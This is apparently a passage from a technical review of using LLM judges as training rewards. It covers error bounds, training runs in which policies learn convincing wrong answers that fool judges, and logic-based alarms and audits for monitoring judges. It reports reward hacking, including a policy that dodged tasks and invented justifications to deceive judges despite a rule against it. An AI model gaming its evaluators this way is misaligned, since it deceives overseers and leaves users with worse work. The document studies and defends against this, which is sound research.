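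Some of these upper bounds are very loose. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and $K$, with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models, from three model families, on grade-school maths problems. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. It solved only 3% of the items, so correct answers were rare. On 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest plain mean of the five scores gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, while perfect choices would have reached 36.7%. The rate was 7.5% for the single reward model that did best on separate data, 9.2% for CARE, and 10.8% for weights based on the covariance of the errors. None of these three differed reliably from the plain mean.

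Averaging reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of candidate. In another of their tests, also with 32 candidates, averaging four reward models instead of using one cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 but the loss of quality only from 1.80 to 1.62. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This test used a different reward model to measure true quality, so that model's errors affect these figures.

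### The condition that training breaks

In the theorem, the $K$ responses come from a fixed model. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that changes what it proposes in response to earlier scores. They require that, given everything the search has seen, the next response's error still averages zero and has tails no heavier than before. The extension therefore doesn't cover a search that moves toward responses the panel overrates.

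Training does this when it spreads a flaw. If a false pass counts as an error of +1 and a false fail as −1, a judge's average error was +0.02 at the start of the example where a flaw grew from 2% to 52% of responses. That was close to what the theorem requires, but the average rose to +0.45 by the end. Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover a policy and judges that change together during training, because the condition can fail.

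### Two anchors instead of one

Estimating the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The anchor is often a stronger judge, which also makes mistakes. If it overrates a response, every judge in the panel seems to underrate that response by the same amount, which looks just like a shared error. An anchor whose error has variance $\tau^2$ therefore inflates the estimated shared variance by $\tau^2$.

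Using two anchors can remove the inflation. The developer computes each judge's error relative to each anchor, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors instead of the variance of one. The anchors' errors cancel if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, adding noise with a variance between 0.25 and 1 to the anchors raised the one-anchor estimate to between 0.87 and 1.63. The two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.004 of the true value.

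Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models therefore tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders on open-ended prompts, where developers most need judges. Pairing an exact check with a model would be more credible, but only for tasks that have such a check.

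Even with good anchors, the estimate needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab turned it into a guarantee about the chosen response and tested it on the maths problems, using the answer key as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. All 855 guarantees they calculated were correct but useless, because they were no tighter than the range of possible scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the variance would take around 100,000 pairs.

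### From choosing the best response to training a policy

Even without training, choosing the best of $K$ responses changes the judges' rates on the chosen responses. If the single judge from the exact case picks one of four responses, breaking ties at random, then 85% of the chosen responses are correct and its specificity on them is 0.375. Selection is also related to training in theory. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, the distribution of best-of-$K$ responses is close to the optimal policy at the same KL divergence from the old policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces best-of-$K$ with the tilted policy as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but calculates that policy from 8,192 responses per prompt written by the old policy.

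Best-of-$K$ and training differ most in how far they can move from the old policy. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), the KL divergence between best-of-$K$ and the old policy is at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which is 2.5 for 32 candidates. Suppose that a flaw which fools every judge appears in one of the old policy's responses in 100,000. Only about one set of 32 in 3,000 would contain it, so selection could rarely choose it. A policy trained to produce the flaw every time would have a KL divergence of $\log 100{,}000 = 11.5$ from the old policy. Best-of-$K$ would need at least about 270,000 candidates to reach that.

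Training can make the flaw common in small steps. At 1,024 responses per update, the flaw would appear about once every 100 updates. On a hard prompt where the other 15 responses fail, the flawed response would get the largest possible advantage, and the policy would become more likely to produce the flaw on other prompts too. The KL penalty might not prevent this. With $\beta = 0.04$, a policy that always produced the flaw would incur a penalty of 0.04 × 11.5 = 0.46, which is less than the 1-point difference in reward between a pass and a fail.

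The search bound does have a counterpart for training. Put the panel's error $\bar e$ in place of the reward in the formula for $F$ from the exact case. Since $F$ can't exceed $\beta\log Z$, any policy $P$ at a KL divergence of $D$ from the old one satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\bar e] \le \beta D + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[e^{\bar e/\beta}\right] \le \beta D + \frac{V}{2\beta}$$

The second step makes the same assumption about the error's tails as Afrin and Shihab's theorem. Minimizing the right side over $\beta$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2VD}$. For the panel of four judges with $V = 0.625$, a policy at a divergence of 11.5 could have an average error of up to 3.8, compared with 2.1 for the best of 32.

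This bound covers any way of training the policy, but it is guaranteed only if the assumption about the tails is true, and a developer can't check that on a realistic sample. Suppose the rare flaw makes the panel overrate a response by 5. If the assumption held with $V = 0.625$, an error that large would occur at most about twice in a billion responses. The flaw occurs once in 100,000, so the assumption is false, and a policy that always used the flaw would have an average error of 5, which exceeds the bound of 3.8. Yet the flaw adds only 0.00025 to the measured variance, and a sample of a few hundred responses from the old policy would almost certainly not contain it. *Checking the Checkers* calls the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under group-relative training the largest open gap in the field.

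## What have training runs against LLM judges shown?

The idea of combining graders to make them harder for a policy to exploit predates LLM judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Other teams have since trained policies against prompted language models and measured response quality separately from the reward. Their runs test whether judges' error rates shift during training, as the theory in the previous section predicts, and how much harm this does.

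### Four judges with equal weights

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their method, RLME, asks each judge "Is the answer correct?" and records the probability it gives to "Yes". The judge sees the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With judges $j = 1, \dots, J$, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

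$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} v_j \log p_j(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$$

The developer chooses the weights $v_j$ before training. RLME doesn't estimate them from the verdicts or update them later.

In the first experiment, the policy was the only judge of its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run, and across six trials it stayed close to the accuracy of a policy trained on the answer key. Rentschler and Roberts then repeated the experiment and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was right in place of reasoning.

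To test whether a panel would prevent this, they added three fixed judges, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and weighted all four equally. The reward became smoother, as expected from averaging, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the panel's reward kept rising.

Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging probabilities because one low probability can keep the reward low. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the mean probability is 0.75, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. Even under this stricter reward, training produced empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

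RLME tested equal weights, so it is not direct evidence about weights estimated with the Dawid-Skene model. Estimated weights would probably not have helped much in this case, though, because Dawid-Skene gives less weight to a judge that objects when most judges accept the same empty reasoning.

Rentschler and Roberts found that it helped to include the correct answer in the judge's instructions for a small fraction of training prompts. In long training, accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts had answers, and declined slightly but did not collapse when only 1% did. They appear to have tested this with the policy as its own single judge, so it is unclear whether 1% would also prevent collapse with a panel of judges.

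So few answers may have been enough partly because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". Suppose that replacing the reasoning with an empty assurance makes the answer wrong but raises that probability from 0.9 to 0.99. The reward then rises by about 0.1. On a prompt where the judge can see the correct answer, the probability might instead fall to 0.001, which lowers the reward by 6.8. If one prompt in 100 is like this, the average loss is about 0.07 per prompt, which is not far below the gain. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the same prompts could lower the average reward by at most 0.01, so 1% may not be enough.

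### Wrong answers become harder to catch

In RLME, accuracy rose before it fell, but it hardly changed in the runs Zhou (2026) describes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K in rounds of self-play, using verdicts from a judge that couldn't see the correct answer. For a model with four billion parameters, the judge's pass rate on the test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

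Zhou also had the original judge, with its weights fixed, grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after a round of training. The judge passed 65% of the early ones and 89% of the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 93%, so the judge that was strictest at the start ended up with the highest false positive rate. The policy gave about as many wrong answers as before, but they had become more convincing. When Zhou instead trained on exact matches with the answer key as a control, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's pass rate stayed about the same, so the inflated pass rates came from optimising against the judge.

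*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this shift for eight judges, with one fixed judge in each run. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on GSM8K with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. The reward was the judge's probability that the answer was correct. To measure error rates, Wang chose a pass mark at which the judge passed 80% of correct responses at the start of the run, and kept it fixed throughout.

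The table lists the seven judges that graded the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. The second column gives each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct response above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC at start | Specificity at start | Specificity, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 55% | 1% | 9% |
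| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 57% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 55% | 9% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 74% | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 84% | 53% | 33% |

Every judge lost specificity, although the judges themselves did not change. Most of the wrong answers that Wang examined were fluent, confident solutions with a missing step or an arithmetic error. They weren't unusually long, so a length penalty would not have removed them. On average, a judge's false positive rate moved 30% of the way from its initial value to 100% in fewer than 50 steps, or about 3,200 responses.

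None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average held-out accuracy by more than four percentage points at any checkpoint. With correct labels as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with correct labels, so its flat accuracy under Qwen2.5 7B doesn't show that the judge was the cause. The fall to 2% under OLMo-2 1B suggests that the judge was the cause, since training on correct labels produced no such decline.

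Accuracy on the training responses was a misleading measure of problem-solving ability. For the larger policy under Qwen2.5 3B, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers to held-out problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When the policy instead wrote its most probable answer to each problem, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is within sampling error. Training had mainly made the random samples more like the most probable answer.

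Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. In a planned comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a larger policy, but training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study doesn't establish what happens when a policy is clearly stronger than its judge.

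Even the AUC is only a rough guide. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B started almost level, but ended with specificities of 24% and 14%. Wang notes other research in which more accurate verifiers for maths remained open to exploitation, especially after fine-tuning. (An AI agent ran Wang's experiments and drafted the paper. Wang, the sole author, designed the study and checked the results.)

### Do the same errors fool other judges?

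Using different judges in a panel helps only if one judge is likely to reject an error that another accepts. According to Wang, Zhou found that errors learned against one judge transferred across model families. Wang's own results are more mixed. Wang had Llama-3.2 3B regrade wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted, then compared its false positive rate with its rate before training. Wang reports the increase on a scale from 0 (no increase) to 1 (Llama passes every wrong answer).

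The scores were 0.05 and −0.18 for answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, so there was little or no transfer. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 for answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges. Some of the answers behind the highest scores were correct but had been counted as wrong because the program that extracted the final answers misread them.

These figures suggest that a second judge from another family would catch many of the errors a policy learns when trained against the first. But Wang never trained a policy against both judges together. Such a run would favour errors that both judges miss, because those would earn the most reward. The regrading test therefore probably overstates how much protection a mixed panel would give. In RLME, where the policy trained against four judges at once, the protection did not last.

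### When the independent measure is another judge

Runs on maths problems are easy to check because the answers are known. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied general instructions, most of which have no answer key. Their standard of quality was a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

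After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed only slightly on a fixed test set, but training against them produced very different results. With non-reasoning judges, the reward rose while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against reasoning judges, including one with only four billion parameters, earned high scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

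The responses showed that the policy had learned to avoid the requested task and invent a justification, which convinced the judges that this was the right response. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Liu and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in early tests and added a rule against it to the instructions for gpt-oss-120b, but the policy still got round the rule.

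The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, was a poor check because it was not independent of the training judges. The reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores, so they probably shared many of its errors. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues also report that training against judges that reasoned for longer produced better policies. But they measured quality with gpt-oss-120b, so the higher scores could reflect better responses, more effective deception or both.

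### Runs in which the judge held up

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a more encouraging result with a single judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 100 steps, using a judge with 26 billion parameters that never saw the correct answers. The judge gives probabilities for the options "correct" and "incorrect". Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged these over both orders of the options and calibrated them on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. They changed only the reward between runs and measured accuracy on 500 separate problems:

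| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve under rewards unrelated to correctness. In this experiment, it made no clear difference, so most of the gain came from the information in the judge's verdicts.

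Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the judge's calibration error on the 25,600 responses the policy wrote during training. They sorted the responses into ten groups by the judge's probability and compared the average probability in each group with the share of correct responses. The average difference was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. These figures compare two judges during training, so they don't show whether either judge's calibration changed from before training to after. The calibrated judge's average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, which is better evidence of stability.

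Better calibration doesn't seem to explain the lack of exploitation. The ordinary judge also underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout, by 9 to 13 points, yet the policy trained on its verdicts still improved. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies could easily be due to chance. Both judges also ranked this policy's responses very well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943, while the best judge in Wang's study started at 0.885.

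The judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on problems that the original model usually got wrong. On average, the judge gave this policy's responses a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Even so, the share of wrong answers that the judge rated correct stayed at 9% to 10%, and accuracy on the separate test rose by 1.9 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one run per reward and one policy, and the judge comes from their own company.

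An audit in *Beyond Reasoning* gives stronger evidence that a judge stayed reliable, but the judge had an easier task. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct provided the training reward by comparing short factual answers with the correct answer. Human annotators rejected 44 of 100 answers sampled before training and 36 of 100 sampled after it, and the judge had passed none of these 80. Its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passed, rose from 80% (45 of 56) before training to 92% (59 of 64) after.

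The judge passed none of the 36 wrong answers in this sample, but its false positive rate after training could still have been as high as 8% (the upper 95% confidence limit). A rise like those in Zhou's and Wang's runs would have been obvious, though. This run probably differed from theirs because the judge could see the correct answer and because a short answer gives a policy little room to be persuasive. For the warfarin question, the judge can't see a correct answer, and the answers aren't short.

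### Why the error rate does not predict the result

A judge's sensitivity and specificity measure how often it errs, but the effect on training also depends on which responses it misjudges. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false pass is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

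Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a program that checks sums of decimal numbers. They used no LLM judge, which meant that they knew every error exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with several kinds of error:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fails or passes answers at random | slower improvement, similar final level |
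| Fails correct answers in a certain format | slower improvement, similar final level |
| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | improvement stops early |
| Passes any response that contains a certain polite opening word | improvement stops early |
| Passes any response that contains a certain programming term | accuracy falls to almost zero |

The policy learned to avoid the format that the checker wrongly failed, so these false fails only delayed its learning. False passes were more damaging because the policy learned to produce responses that the checker wrongly passed. When the checker passed near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

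The two keywords had different effects because each led the policy to answer differently. With the polite opening, the policy still worked through the sum and mostly got it right, but with the programming term it began writing text that looked like code and made up the result. Training then reinforced these code-like answers, which interfered with the arithmetic.

Accuracy could collapse even when the checker's initial false positive rate was very low. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only limited the improvement, while one that accepted them on only one side caused a collapse, despite making fewer errors. Even a perfect estimate of the checker's initial error rates, whether from Dawid-Skene or another method, would therefore not have predicted which policy would fail.

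*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why some wrong verdicts do little harm. It studies majority voting over a policy's own answers rather than judges' verdicts. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The most common answer is often wrong, yet training on it can recover much of the benefit of training with an answer key.

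Their explanation is that each update adds up gradients from the whole batch. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the policy's parameters. With batches of the usual size, the other prompts cause more than 99% of the change in what the policy writes for any one prompt. Wrong labels largely cancel if they push in unrelated directions, but add up if they all favour the same kind of response.

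Wilson and colleagues make this exact. Let $B$ be the number of prompts and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong label. Let $R$ be the size of the sideways part of the update, relative to the update that correct labels would give. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways errors that wrong labels cause, and $s_g$ is the typical size of the correct gradients. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors on different prompts point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the correct gradients. A value of 0 means the directions are unrelated.

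For example, suppose 20% of labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, increasing the batch from 256 prompts to 4,096 cuts $R$ from 0.18 to 0.05. If the errors are as aligned as the correct gradients, the same increase cuts $R$ only from 0.26 to 0.20, and no batch size can bring it below 0.20.

Using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues compared the expected direction of each update with that of an update from correct labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping 20% of labels at random gave an estimate of 1.01, which is 1 within sampling error. Choosing the 20% by response length gave 0.29, and flipping 31% this way gave −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority voting scored 0.997.

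A majority vote of judges may be less safe than a majority vote of the policy's own answers. When a policy's most common answer is wrong, the mistake is usually specific to the problem. But a judge that prefers a confident tone does so on every prompt, so its errors point in the same direction. An existing reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested scored 0.982, an error of about 11 degrees. That seems small for one update, but a long run can repeat the error at every step, and training can make the responses that cause it more common.

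Even training on majority votes raised accuracy less than training on correct answers over a full run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and scored the most common of its 64 answers to each test problem. That answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes, and 84.5% after training on correct answers.

### What separates the successful runs from the failures?

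The table compares the runs. A dash means that there was only one source of verdicts and so nothing to weight.

| Run | Judges | Weights | Length of training | Independent measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLME panel (Rentschler and Roberts) | four, including the policy | equal, fixed | long past the peak in accuracy | answer key | accuracy rose, then collapsed |
| RLME with 1% of answers shown | the policy itself | – | long past the peak in accuracy | answer key | slight decline, no collapse |
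| Zhou | one | – | up to five rounds | answer key | pass rate rose, accuracy flat |
| Wang | one per run | – | 150–250 steps | answer key | specificity fell, accuracy flat or lower |
| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning | one per run | – | up to 1,200 steps | stronger judge | reward rose, measured quality fell |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning | one per run | – | up to 1,200 steps | stronger judge | high scores from deceptive responses |
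| Agnihotri and Kapoor | one, calibrated | – | 100 steps | answer key | accuracy rose by 4.6 points |
| *Beyond Reasoning* | one that saw the answer | – | eight passes through the data | human labels for 200 answers | accuracy rose, no false passes found |
| Egashira and colleagues | exact checker with added errors | – | one pass through the data | exact checker | delay, plateau or collapse |
| Wilson and colleagues | none; vote of 16 policy answers | equal | 20 steps | answer key | smaller gain than with correct answers |

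Only the RLME panel and RaRE, the two-judge reward described earlier, combined several judges. For each response, RaRE weighted the judges by their confidence. Neither run compared equal weights with weights based on estimated error rates, so how that choice affects training is unknown.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge held up while Wang's judges didn't, and a difference in the judges' ability seems the more likely explanation, since a judge that makes fewer errors gives the policy fewer to exploit. This would also fit Wang's finding that better judges lost less specificity. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a small KL penalty, while Wang used none, but that seems less likely to explain the difference. The amount of training doesn't explain it, because Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy wrote more responses (25,600 in 100 steps) than Wang's policies did (about 9,600 in 150 steps).

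Nearly all of these tasks had known answers, which made the runs easy to measure, but developers need judges for tasks without known answers. Only Liu and colleagues trained on open-ended instructions, where success is much harder to verify, and their policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge meant to measure its quality.

A short run can also end before accuracy collapses. In RLME, accuracy first passed 90%, and if Rentschler and Roberts had stopped training then, their result would have looked as good as Agnihotri and Kapoor's. A direct test would be to train against the calibrated judge for many more steps and keep checking the responses against the answer key.

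## How can the estimates be checked and corrected during training?

Without an answer key, a developer can check the judges using only their verdicts or pay for anchor labels, which come from a trusted source such as a human expert. The first option costs almost nothing because the judges produce the verdicts anyway. Anchor labels cost far more, but they can expose errors that all the judges share.

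### Tracking agreement

The simplest check is to track how often each pair of judges agrees. If three judges start with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and err independently, any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses, whatever share of the responses is correct. Suppose a flaw then spreads, as in the earlier refitting example, until 48% of responses are wrong and contain it, 40% are correct and 12% are plainly wrong. Judges that miss the flaw pass 95% of the flawed responses, and judges that catch it pass 10%.

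| | A and B agree | A and C agree | B and C agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flaw spreads | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Flaw fools A | 49% | 49% | 82% |
| Flaw fools A and B | 86% | 49% | 49% |
| Flaw fools all three | 86% | 86% | 86% |

When only Judge A misses a flaw, its agreement with the others falls by 33 points, which would be obvious in a single batch. But the judge that disagrees with the others may be the one that is right. When A and B both miss the flaw, Judge C disagrees with them because it is the only one that catches it. When all three miss the flaw, agreement rises by four points. A developer could easily mistake this for an improvement, since agreement also rises when the policy writes clearer answers.

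*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) also describes an estimator that assumes three judges make independent errors and can signal when their errors are correlated, although it would miss cases like the copied judges in the earlier example.

### Alarms based on logic

If two judges disagree about whether a response is correct, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this observation to a whole set of responses. The developer chooses a standard, such as a sensitivity and specificity above 50%. For every possible number of correct responses in the set, the alarm checks whether all the judges could meet the standard. If no number allows this, at least one judge has failed it. This is a proof about the responses in the set, so it has no false positives and doesn't require conditional independence.

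Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, give the equations for two labels. For pass/fail judges they lead to a simple rule. Let $K$ of $N$ responses be correct, and let the standard be $t$. A judge that meets it passes more than $tK$ correct responses and fewer than $(1-t)(N-K)$ wrong ones. Its total number of passes $P$ therefore satisfies

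$$tK < P < tK + (1-t)N$$

$K$ is unknown but the same for every judge, so the pass counts of all judges that meet the standard lie in the same window of width $(1-t)N$. The alarm goes off if two judges' counts differ by at least that much.

For example, suppose Judge A passes 80 of 100 responses, Judge B passes 20, and the standard is 50%. The counts differ by 60, more than the allowed 50, which triggers the alarm. If only 30 responses are correct, A must have passed at least 50 of the 70 wrong ones, so its specificity is at most 29%. If 70 are correct, B passed at most 20 of them, so its sensitivity is at most 29%. At least one judge fails for any number of correct responses $K$, but which one depends on $K$, so the alarm can't identify the faulty judge. If A had passed only 60, there would be no alarm, because both judges could meet the standard with 30 correct responses.

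Comparing two judges' verdicts on each response can reveal errors even when their pass counts are equal. Two pass/fail judges disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each is right on more than 80% of responses, they disagree on less than 40%, so disagreement on 40% or more proves that at least one judge is right on 80% or less.

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) tested the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders choose the better of two models' answers or call a tie. One grader chose the first model 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other grader's counts were 4, 18 and 3. These counts alone were enough to prove that at least one grader was no more than 50% accurate on at least one of the three labels. The alarm would have gone off for any required accuracy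 above about 46%. Measured against a majority of human experts, one grader was right on only 14% of the ties, far below that threshold.

The alarm stays silent when all the judges make the same errors. If they all pass the same 83 of 100 responses, those 83 could be the correct ones and every judge could be perfect. In the example where the flaw fools all three judges, they pass equally many responses and any two disagree on 14%. The alarm could then show only that some judge falls short of a 93% standard, although every judge's specificity is 0.22. The alarm was slightly more sensitive before the flaw spread, when the judges disagreed on 18% of responses.

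Corrada-Emmanuel and his co-authors note that outside information about the number of correct responses can help. If a labelled sample shows that about 40 of the 100 responses are correct, each judge that passes 83 of them must have passed at least 43 of the 60 wrong ones. Its specificity is at most 0.28, even though the judges hardly disagree.

### Why verdicts alone are not enough

Afrin and Shihab's proof rules out finding shared errors from the judges' scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar limit for a monitor that sees the whole training record, including all gradients and probabilities. The proof covers a policy trained on the pass/fail verdicts of one fixed verifier that never fails a correct response. Training would proceed identically whether or not some of the passed responses were wrong, so the monitor would raise an alarm equally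 often in both cases.

Knowing that some passed responses are wrong isn't enough, because the record doesn't show which ones. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong passes without losing correct responses. If the correct responses among those that passed were wrong and the wrong ones correct, the same update would have the opposite effect. A penalty for moving away from the old policy has the same limitation.

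A panel provides more information than one verifier, because disagreement proves that some judge made an error. But when every judge passes a response, the verdicts alone can't show whether the judges are all wrong. Knowledge from outside the verdicts can help, such as the developer's knowledge that a correct answer about warfarin must mention bleeding.

### Testing calibration on a new policy

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small number of anchor labels to test whether a judge calibrated on one policy remains accurate on another. They first fit a function $f$ that predicts the label $Y$ from the judge's score $S$ and, optionally, other features $X$ such as length. They then label some of the new policy's responses and test whether the average error is zero:

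$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0$$

This average equals the difference between the policy's true average quality and the calibrated judge's average score. For a panel, the posterior replaces $f$, and $Y$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They calibrated GPT-4.1-nano as the judge on the responses of Llama 3.3 70B, then applied the calibration to four other policies. Three passed the test: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, failed, and the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

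GPT-5 supplied the anchor labels, so the test would have missed any errors that GPT-5 shared with the judge. None of the policies had been trained against the judge, and a deliberately unhelpful policy is probably easier to detect than one that has learned to be convincing.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With pass/fail labels, the margin of error is at most 14 points for 50 labels and 7 points for 200. Either number is enough to detect the refitted model's error in the earlier example, where it put the share of correct responses at 88% when the true share was 40%, but neither is enough to detect a five-point error reliably.

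When a policy fails the test, the developer can add the average error to the judge's estimate, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate with labels from the new policy. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a safe reward, because errors can cancel. Suppose a fifth of responses sound confident and have a posterior of 0.9 but a 0.5 chance of being correct. The rest have a posterior of 0.7 and a 0.8 chance of being correct. The average error is zero, so the policy passes, but the confident responses get a higher reward even though they are less likely to be correct.

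This limitation is serious for GRPO, where the errors that matter differ between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing ten score ranges separately, which would catch the confident responses here. A developer could also label one high-reward and one low-reward response to each of several prompts and check whether the high-reward responses are correct more often.

Calibration can also fail simply because the policy improves. In a separate experiment on pairwise preferences, Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with the standard correction for a single judge's verdict, described in the section on rewards. That correction estimates the share of correct responses by adjusting the judge's overall pass rate.

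Their own method was more precise when the calibration data had the same share of positive labels as the test data, 51%. When the calibration data had only 30%, the method's estimates were 0.14 too low, while the correction's average bias stayed below 0.01. This favours using sensitivity and specificity during training, because the share of correct responses changes. But the correction fails if sensitivity and specificity change too. When the flaw fools all three judges, each passes 83% of responses, and correcting with the old sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 91% correct when the true share is 40%.

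### How many labels does an audit need?

To measure a specificity $c$ to within $d$ at 95% confidence, an audit needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,c(1-c)}{d^2}$$

wrong responses. For a specificity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, that is 139. The developer doesn't know in advance which responses are wrong, so the number of random responses to label depends on how many the policy gets right:

| Share of responses that are correct | Random responses to label |
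|---|---|
| 50% | 280 |
| 80% | 700 |
| 89% | 1,260 |
| 95% | 2,780 |

One audit takes about 105 hours of expert time at 89% accuracy and five minutes per label. The same labels can be used to check every judge on the panel. The calculation assumes independent responses, so the developer should take only one response per prompt.

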